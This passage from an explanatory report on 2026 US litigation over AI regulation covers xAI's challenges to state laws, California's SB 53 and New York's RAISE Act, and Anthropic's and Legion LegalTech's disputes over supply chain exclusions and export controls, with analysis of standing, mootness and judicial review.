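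Two opponents of the suit told Transformer they expect California to win. On November 18, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's ruling, and the court had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Developers have to comply with the law in the meantime.

### xAI's suit against Minnesota

xAI's third suit concerns a ban on conduct. Minnesota's HF 1606 prohibits AI "nudification", which means altering a picture of someone to add realistic intimate parts that the original did not show. Each violation can cost $500,000. xAI argued that the law restricts speech because of its content and bans too much lawful expression along with the harmful images.

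xAI filed its complaint on July 27, five days before the law took effect and almost three months after Minnesota enacted it. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused an emergency order on July 31 because waiting that long suggested that the harm was not immediate. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that in August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting xAI. Such a statement gives the court the government's opinion without making the government a party.

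Despite the department's support, the judge denied a preliminary injunction on September 4, again mainly because xAI had waited too long. The judge also found no irreparable harm and thought the public interest favored the state "steeply", but did not discuss whether the law violates the First Amendment. xAI appealed the same day.

Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety. That limit applies only to the bill they draft for Congress, so the Justice Department could oppose a nudification ban even though such a law also protects children.

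### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The state laws most directly aimed at frontier developers are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order.

Both laws apply mainly to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with over 10^26 computing operations. Neither requires a license.

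| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Published safety plan | How the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks | Similar |
| Reports of serious safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

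California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and it protects employees who report dangers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The Justice Department's filings in Colorado and Minnesota challenge laws on discrimination and fake nude images, not SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In June, Sokhansanj and Arnold still described free speech challenges to transparency laws like SB 53 as a possibility. The greater danger to both laws for now is xAI's appeal over AB 2013. Transformer reports that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, although the case concerns none of them.

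The other theories are weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Equal protection is irrelevant because neither law involves race or sex. SB 53 is hard to call protectionist under the Commerce Clause because many of the companies it burdens are based in California. The two states also require similar documents, which weakens the complaint about a patchwork. Their deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a developer can comply with both by meeting the shorter one. New York might have more trouble if it tried to regulate how a developer uses an unreleased model inside a California laboratory, because that use has only a loose connection to New York.

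A conflict with federal law is also hard to find. The government's framework for reviewing new models is voluntary, so a developer breaks no federal law by publishing what California requires. If officials gave a developer secret information during a review, SB 53 would let the developer redact it from what it publishes on national security grounds. California also lets its emergency services office accept incident reports made under a comparable federal system in place of its own. Congress could displace both state laws by passing a statute, but the President cannot displace them just by preferring a lighter standard.

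Compelled speech is the difficult issue, and some parts of SB 53 are more vulnerable to that challenge than others. Requiring a developer to publish the safety plan it already follows resembles requiring a social media company to publish its existing policies, which the Ninth Circuit suggested a state may do. An incident report is also mostly factual. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, the developer can report when it happened and what the model did without taking sides in any debate.

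A risk assessment requires more judgment, because the developer has to estimate how likely its product is to contribute to a disaster, and experts disagree about that. Courts have blocked cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disputed the risk. A developer could argue that AI catastrophe is at least as controversial and could quote Trump, who called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. California would answer that SB 53 lets each developer state its own conclusion, while the glyphosate warning made companies repeat the state's. A developer that considers the risk negligible may say so, as long as it is honest about how it reached that view. California's answer is fairly good, but the Ninth Circuit blocked the children's safety law even though that law also let companies write their own assessments.

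The Justice Department would probably need a company's help to bring this free speech claim, because the government has no free speech rights of its own. It can sue a state directly only when a state law interferes with federal law. Some large developers have little reason to help. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and companies that already publish safety plans benefit when their competitors must do the same. xAI, which has already sued three states, is the developer most likely to help.

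## Why some disputes reach a judge in time and others do not

A court can stop an unlawful government measure only if someone with a right to sue files in the correct court while the measure is still in force. Anthropic met these conditions when it challenged the supply chain designations, and it received a final ruling on each within seven months. No court has ruled on the export letter. Anthropic did not challenge it, and the customer that sued dropped its case after Commerce withdrew the letter.

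### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

*Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* (Pearl, 2026) describes Legion LegalTech, a San Jose startup whose software drafts pleadings and motions from the case documents that customers upload. Legion relies on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic from serving those developers without a license, and Anthropic then switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

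Legion sued the United States on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also said it had a contractual right to use Fable. Harvard Law Review noted that the complaint invoked IEEPA's protection for "informational materials".

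Legion LegalTech asked the judge to annul the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that it could never regain the ground it lost to competitors, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

That claim was probably exaggerated, because Fable had been public for only three days and Legion's competitors had lost it too. The Next Web wrote on June 24 that both models were still offline. TechSpot reported that Anthropic had already restored Fable with nationality checks, which would have put Legion behind competitors with all-American teams, but The Next Web's account fits better with Commerce's decision to keep Fable under the original order until June 30.

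Legion dropped the suit after the controls ended. Its law firm, Spencer Fane, reported the dismissal on July 31 in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", but no judge ruled on that question.

Commerce partly lifted the controls three days after Legion sued and withdrew them four days later. The lawsuit may have added some pressure, but no public evidence shows that it did. Anthropic was already negotiating with the government, and Commerce attributed the withdrawal to its new assessment of the risks.

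### Standing

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), it must show that it has suffered or will soon suffer a concrete injury, that the defendant caused the injury, and that a court order would probably remedy it.

Losing a product it was paying for was a concrete injury to Legion. Causation was more complicated because Lutnick had written to Anthropic, not to Legion. The Canadian developers lost access because of the letter itself. Legion's American engineers lost it because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality and chose to disable the models for all of them. The government could have blamed Anthropic for that choice, but in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the census case, the Supreme Court accepted injuries that result from other people's predictable reactions to a government decision. Anthropic had announced that it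 was disabling the models to comply, so Legion would very likely have had standing.

A foreign customer would have had more trouble challenging the order in court. The Next Web reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to Fable and Mythos while evaluating them. The institute could show the same kind of injury as Legion, but it could not have argued that the order violated its freedom of speech, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution.

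### The court that Congress chose

Congress can assign a type of dispute to one court and bar all others from hearing it. Because FASCSA reserves review for the D.C. Circuit, Judge Lin could not rule on the FASCSA exclusion, even though Hegseth signed both designations on the same day.

Anthropic filed in the correct court but risked finding that no court could hear its case yet. The statute provides for review of "covered procurement actions", such as barring a supplier from a contract. In an April 8 order, the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether the department had taken any such action or had only authorized itself to. If it had only authorized itself, Anthropic's petition would have been premature, and the company could not have sued anywhere else in the meantime. The judges decided the merits in September, so they must have concluded that they had jurisdiction.

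The government also suggested that FASCSA gives the court no authority to suspend an exclusion during its review. The judges left that question open because they refused the stay on other grounds. If the government is right, even a company that eventually wins under FASCSA would stay excluded until the final ruling. A future Secretary would then have a good reason to use FASCSA alone and avoid section 3252, since any affected company can challenge an action under that section before a district judge.

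### Export controls and 50 U.S.C. § 4821

Most suits against agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress has largely exempted export controls from it. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, the Act's public comment and judicial review provisions do not apply to Commerce's actions under the 2018 export statute. Congress included a similar exemption in earlier export laws because these decisions involve foreign policy and officials often have to make them quickly.

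Challengers have two options left. They can bring a constitutional claim, because courts don't assume that Congress meant to block those. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a former CIA employee bring a constitutional challenge to his firing for being gay, although he could not use the Administrative Procedure Act. Challengers can also argue that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, but this claim is hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Court required a violation of a specific prohibition in a statute and called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass".

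The D.C. Circuit had already applied this approach to export law. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company sued because Commerce had put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labor. The company lost its request for an injunction because it could not use the ordinary standards of review and was unlikely to show that Commerce had broken a clear command from Congress.

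Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act would probably have failed for the same reason. Legion could have replied that § 4821 exempts only what Commerce does under the export statute, and that an order the statute doesn't authorize isn't exempt. But if courts accepted that reply, the exemption would bar almost no claims of illegality.

The argument that using a model is not an export is strong under ordinary review, where a judge decides independently what the law means. It is much weaker as an *ultra vires* claim, because Commerce could misread the word "export" without violating a specific prohibition. Legion's argument about informational materials was legally more doubtful but better suited to *ultra vires* review, because Congress wrote the protection for those materials as a prohibition. A court would still have had to agree that the protection covers a chatbot.

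A developer could also ignore the letter and raise its objections as a defense if the government prosecuted it. Willful violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would test Lutnick's theory that way.

### Deference and the refused stay

Judges usually accept officials' predictions about national security more readily than their other factual claims. How much this deference matters depends partly on when the judge has to decide. Anthropic requested a stay early, before the D.C. Circuit had fully examined the department's reasons.

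Anthropic asked for the stay on March 11, two days after its petition. To get it, the company had to make a "strong showing" that it would win, which the law firm Jones Walker described as a higher bar than for a preliminary injunction. The judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and found almost no precedent on them, so they decided only whose interests weighed more.

The judges agreed that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost revenue from the government, but they saw the harm as mainly financial. They reasoned that a hearing before the exclusion would have helped the company only to keep its contracts, and that it had not shown that it was saying less in public since the case began. They also pointed to evidence that the dispute had helped its business. Amodei had told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that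 their app was number two in the App Store.

The judges counted in the government's favor the burden of keeping an unwanted supplier during a war. Claude needs regular updates from Anthropic, the two sides had recently disagreed about what Anthropic's terms allowed, and Amodei had publicly called some of the department's statements "just straight up lies". The judges cited *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld Trump's travel ban, for the principle that courts do not lightly override the executive on national security.

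The court somewhat overstated what a stay would have required. Even without the exclusion, the department could have stopped its own use of Claude, as Judge Lin's injunction expressly allowed. The judges' concern was more justified for contractors, because a stay would have let them keep Claude in systems they were building for the military.

Judge Lin ruled in August on the full record and found no evidence in it for the department's prediction of sabotage. Even Thayer, who criticized her ruling and had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, agreed with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

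### Mootness

A case becomes moot when a court can no longer give the plaintiff any effective relief. After June 30, Legion had Fable back and there was no order left to annul. Legion also could not continue the case as a claim for lost income because of the government's immunity.

Legion could have tried two exceptions. Under the first, voluntary cessation, a defendant cannot end a lawsuit just by stopping what it was doing. It must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to do the same thing again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), an American on the No Fly List sued, and the government removed him and declared that it would not put him back on the basis of "currently available information". The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case to continue, because the government had not ruled out listing him again for the same reasons.

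BIS similarly kept the option of imposing new restrictions. It based the withdrawal of the controls on the diversion risks "now presented", and Kessler told Congress in July that BIS still had the tools to restrict other models. The government could answer that it withdrew the controls because Anthropic's new security commitments had changed the facts, not to avoid a judge.

The second exception covers wrongs that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The measure must be too short for a court to finish reviewing it, and the same plaintiff must reasonably expect to face it again. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court found that even two years was too short for a dispute over government contracts, so eighteen days would easily meet the first requirement.

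Legion would have had more trouble meeting the second requirement. It relies on Anthropic and employs Canadians, so another letter like Lutnick's would hurt it again. But the next letter might name a different developer or exempt allied countries, and no later letter about an AI model is publicly known. Voluntary cessation was the better argument because the government has the burden of proof on it.

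Neither exception would have overcome § 4821. Legion would have paid lawyers to argue about a letter that no longer affected it, with a fairly low chance of winning. This probably explains why it dropped the case, although its lawyers have publicly linked the dismissal only to the return of access.

### How far a ruling reaches

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about Trump's order limiting birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that federal judges probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone. A judge may still give the plaintiffs complete relief, even if other people also benefit. The Court did not decide whether judges may set aside an agency's action for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act.

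This limit hardly affected Anthropic, since the government's measures were aimed at one company. Protecting Anthropic also left its customers, and the agencies that wanted Claude, free to use it. In August, Judge Lin annulled the section 3252 designation and ruled against the final orders of eight other agencies, including the Treasury, to stop using Anthropic's products, as MeriTalk reported. Hegseth could still issue the same kind of designation against Google, which could cite Judge Lin's reasoning but would have to bring its own lawsuit.

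*CASA* could have greatly narrowed the relief in Legion's suit. If a judge had annulled Lutnick's letter, Anthropic could have restored Fable to all its customers. But that remedy comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, and § 4821 blocks it for export controls. A judge who found the letter *ultra vires* might have ordered only that the government let Anthropic serve Legion. Anthropic could easily have done that for one named customer, but the others would have had to wait or file their own suits.

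### How long each measure lasted

The table counts days from the date each measure began. For the first two measures, the count stops on April 2, when Judge Lin's injunction took effect after a seven-day hold.

| Measure | Began | Challenge filed | First ruling | Final ruling | Days in force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's and Hegseth's posts | February 27 | March 9 | Injunction on March 26, 17 days after filing | For Anthropic on August 27, 171 days after filing | 34 |
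| Section 3252 designation | March 3 | March 9 | The same injunction | The same ruling | 30 |
| FASCSA exclusion | March 3 | March 9 | Stay refused on April 8, 30 days after filing | For the government on September 25, 200 days after filing | 262 by November 20, and still in force |
| Export license requirement | June 12 | June 23, by Legion | None | None | 18 |

Judge Lin acted quickly, but even her pace would have been too slow for a challenge to the export letter. If Anthropic had sued on June 12 and won an injunction 17 days later, the ruling would have come on June 29, one day before BIS withdrew the controls. Another seven-day hold would have delayed the injunction until July 6. Legion waited eleven days to file, so at the same pace it would have had a ruling on July 10.

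A judge can act faster by issuing a temporary restraining order, which briefly protects a plaintiff until a fuller hearing. In xAI's suit against Minnesota, the judge ruled on an emergency request within four days, although xAI lost. Legion might have obtained a decision before June 30 this way, but it would have needed better evidence that a few more weeks without Fable threatened its survival.

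The time limits favor an official who wants concessions more than a permanent ban. Commerce had Anthropic's commitments after 18 days and could then withdraw its order before a court examined it. Nothing shows that Lutnick planned this, and an emergency measure should end when the emergency does. But without a ruling, Commerce can claim the same power next time.

The FASCSA exclusion shows the opposite problem. Anthropic got a full hearing and a reasoned decision in 200 days, which is fast for an appeals court, but it remained excluded throughout because the court had refused a stay. Even if it had won in September, it could not have recovered most of what it had lost by then.

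### Suing, complying or negotiating

A developer that sues the government can rarely expect to win money. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Anthropic asked the court to declare the company's rights and halt the government's measures. The lawsuit was worthwhile only if the losses avoided by stopping those measures outweighed the legal fees and the damage to relations with the government.

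Anthropic presented evidence of possible contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Its agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million, so most of the feared losses came from other customers. These predictions came from Anthropic itself, which needed to prove harm. The D.C. Circuit found the exact amount unclear but agreed that some of the losses could be significant.

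Anthropic also had to reassure its customers while telling judges how badly the designation was harming it. On March 5, Amodei said publicly that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers. The D.C. Circuit quoted this against the company a month later. Anything a developer in the same position says to keep customers may weaken its request for emergency protection.

A plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction normally has to post a bond to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Judge Lin set Anthropic's bond at $100, which kept this cost of suing low.

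The company also had more outside support than the government. The D.C. Circuit's September opinion lists fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs for Anthropic and one, Thayer's, for the government. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta all supported the company. ACT (2026), an association of app makers, warned that the exclusion could discourage small technology firms from working for the government.

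Anthropic's competitors were more careful. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit, but only in their personal capacities. TechNet (2026) and three other trade associations filed a joint brief, which let member companies object without being named. Microsoft filed under its own name in the California case. It had a commercial interest in the result because it had announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. That investment may have been its reason for filing, but this is a guess.

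Anthropic fought the exclusion but complied with the export letter. In March it sued the Department of War and more than a dozen other agencies, and a White House spokesperson responded by calling it "a radical left, woke company", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. When the export letter came later, Anthropic called it disproportionate but disabled both models the same day, stayed out of Legion's lawsuit and made security commitments to Commerce. When reporters asked about Legion's case, the company pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership".

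Anthropic's stated reasons explain only part of this difference. It told the court in California that giving up its two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded. The department would accept nothing less, so negotiation could not produce a result the company was willing to live with. Anthropic is not known to have explained why it did not sue over the export letter, but several likely reasons follow from the circumstances:

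- Commerce wanted better safeguards and cooperation on releases, which did not conflict with the company's principles.
- The letter took Anthropic's newest models away from all its customers, so each day of delay was more expensive than under an exclusion that mostly affected military work.
- The law gave it a worse chance, because of § 4821.
- It would soon need to show the same officials its next model.

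The first two reasons seem the most important. A company can bargain over safeguards without giving up its identity, and Anthropic got its models back through talks, probably sooner than a judge would have restored them. The legal obstacles would have mattered more if the talks had failed.

A company can also sue and negotiate at the same time. Anthropic kept selling to civilian agencies while it was suing the Department of War, and GSA expanded its agreement with the company two weeks after Anthropic asked for rehearing. OpenAI cooperated from the start over GPT-5.6 and released it broadly after 13 days. Both courts took longer than that to rule on Anthropic's first requests.

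Customers cannot make the same choice. Commerce negotiated with Anthropic over the terms for restoring Fable, but Legion, as a customer, had nothing to offer in exchange for its access. Legion could only wait for Commerce and Anthropic to agree or go to court, and they reached an agreement first.
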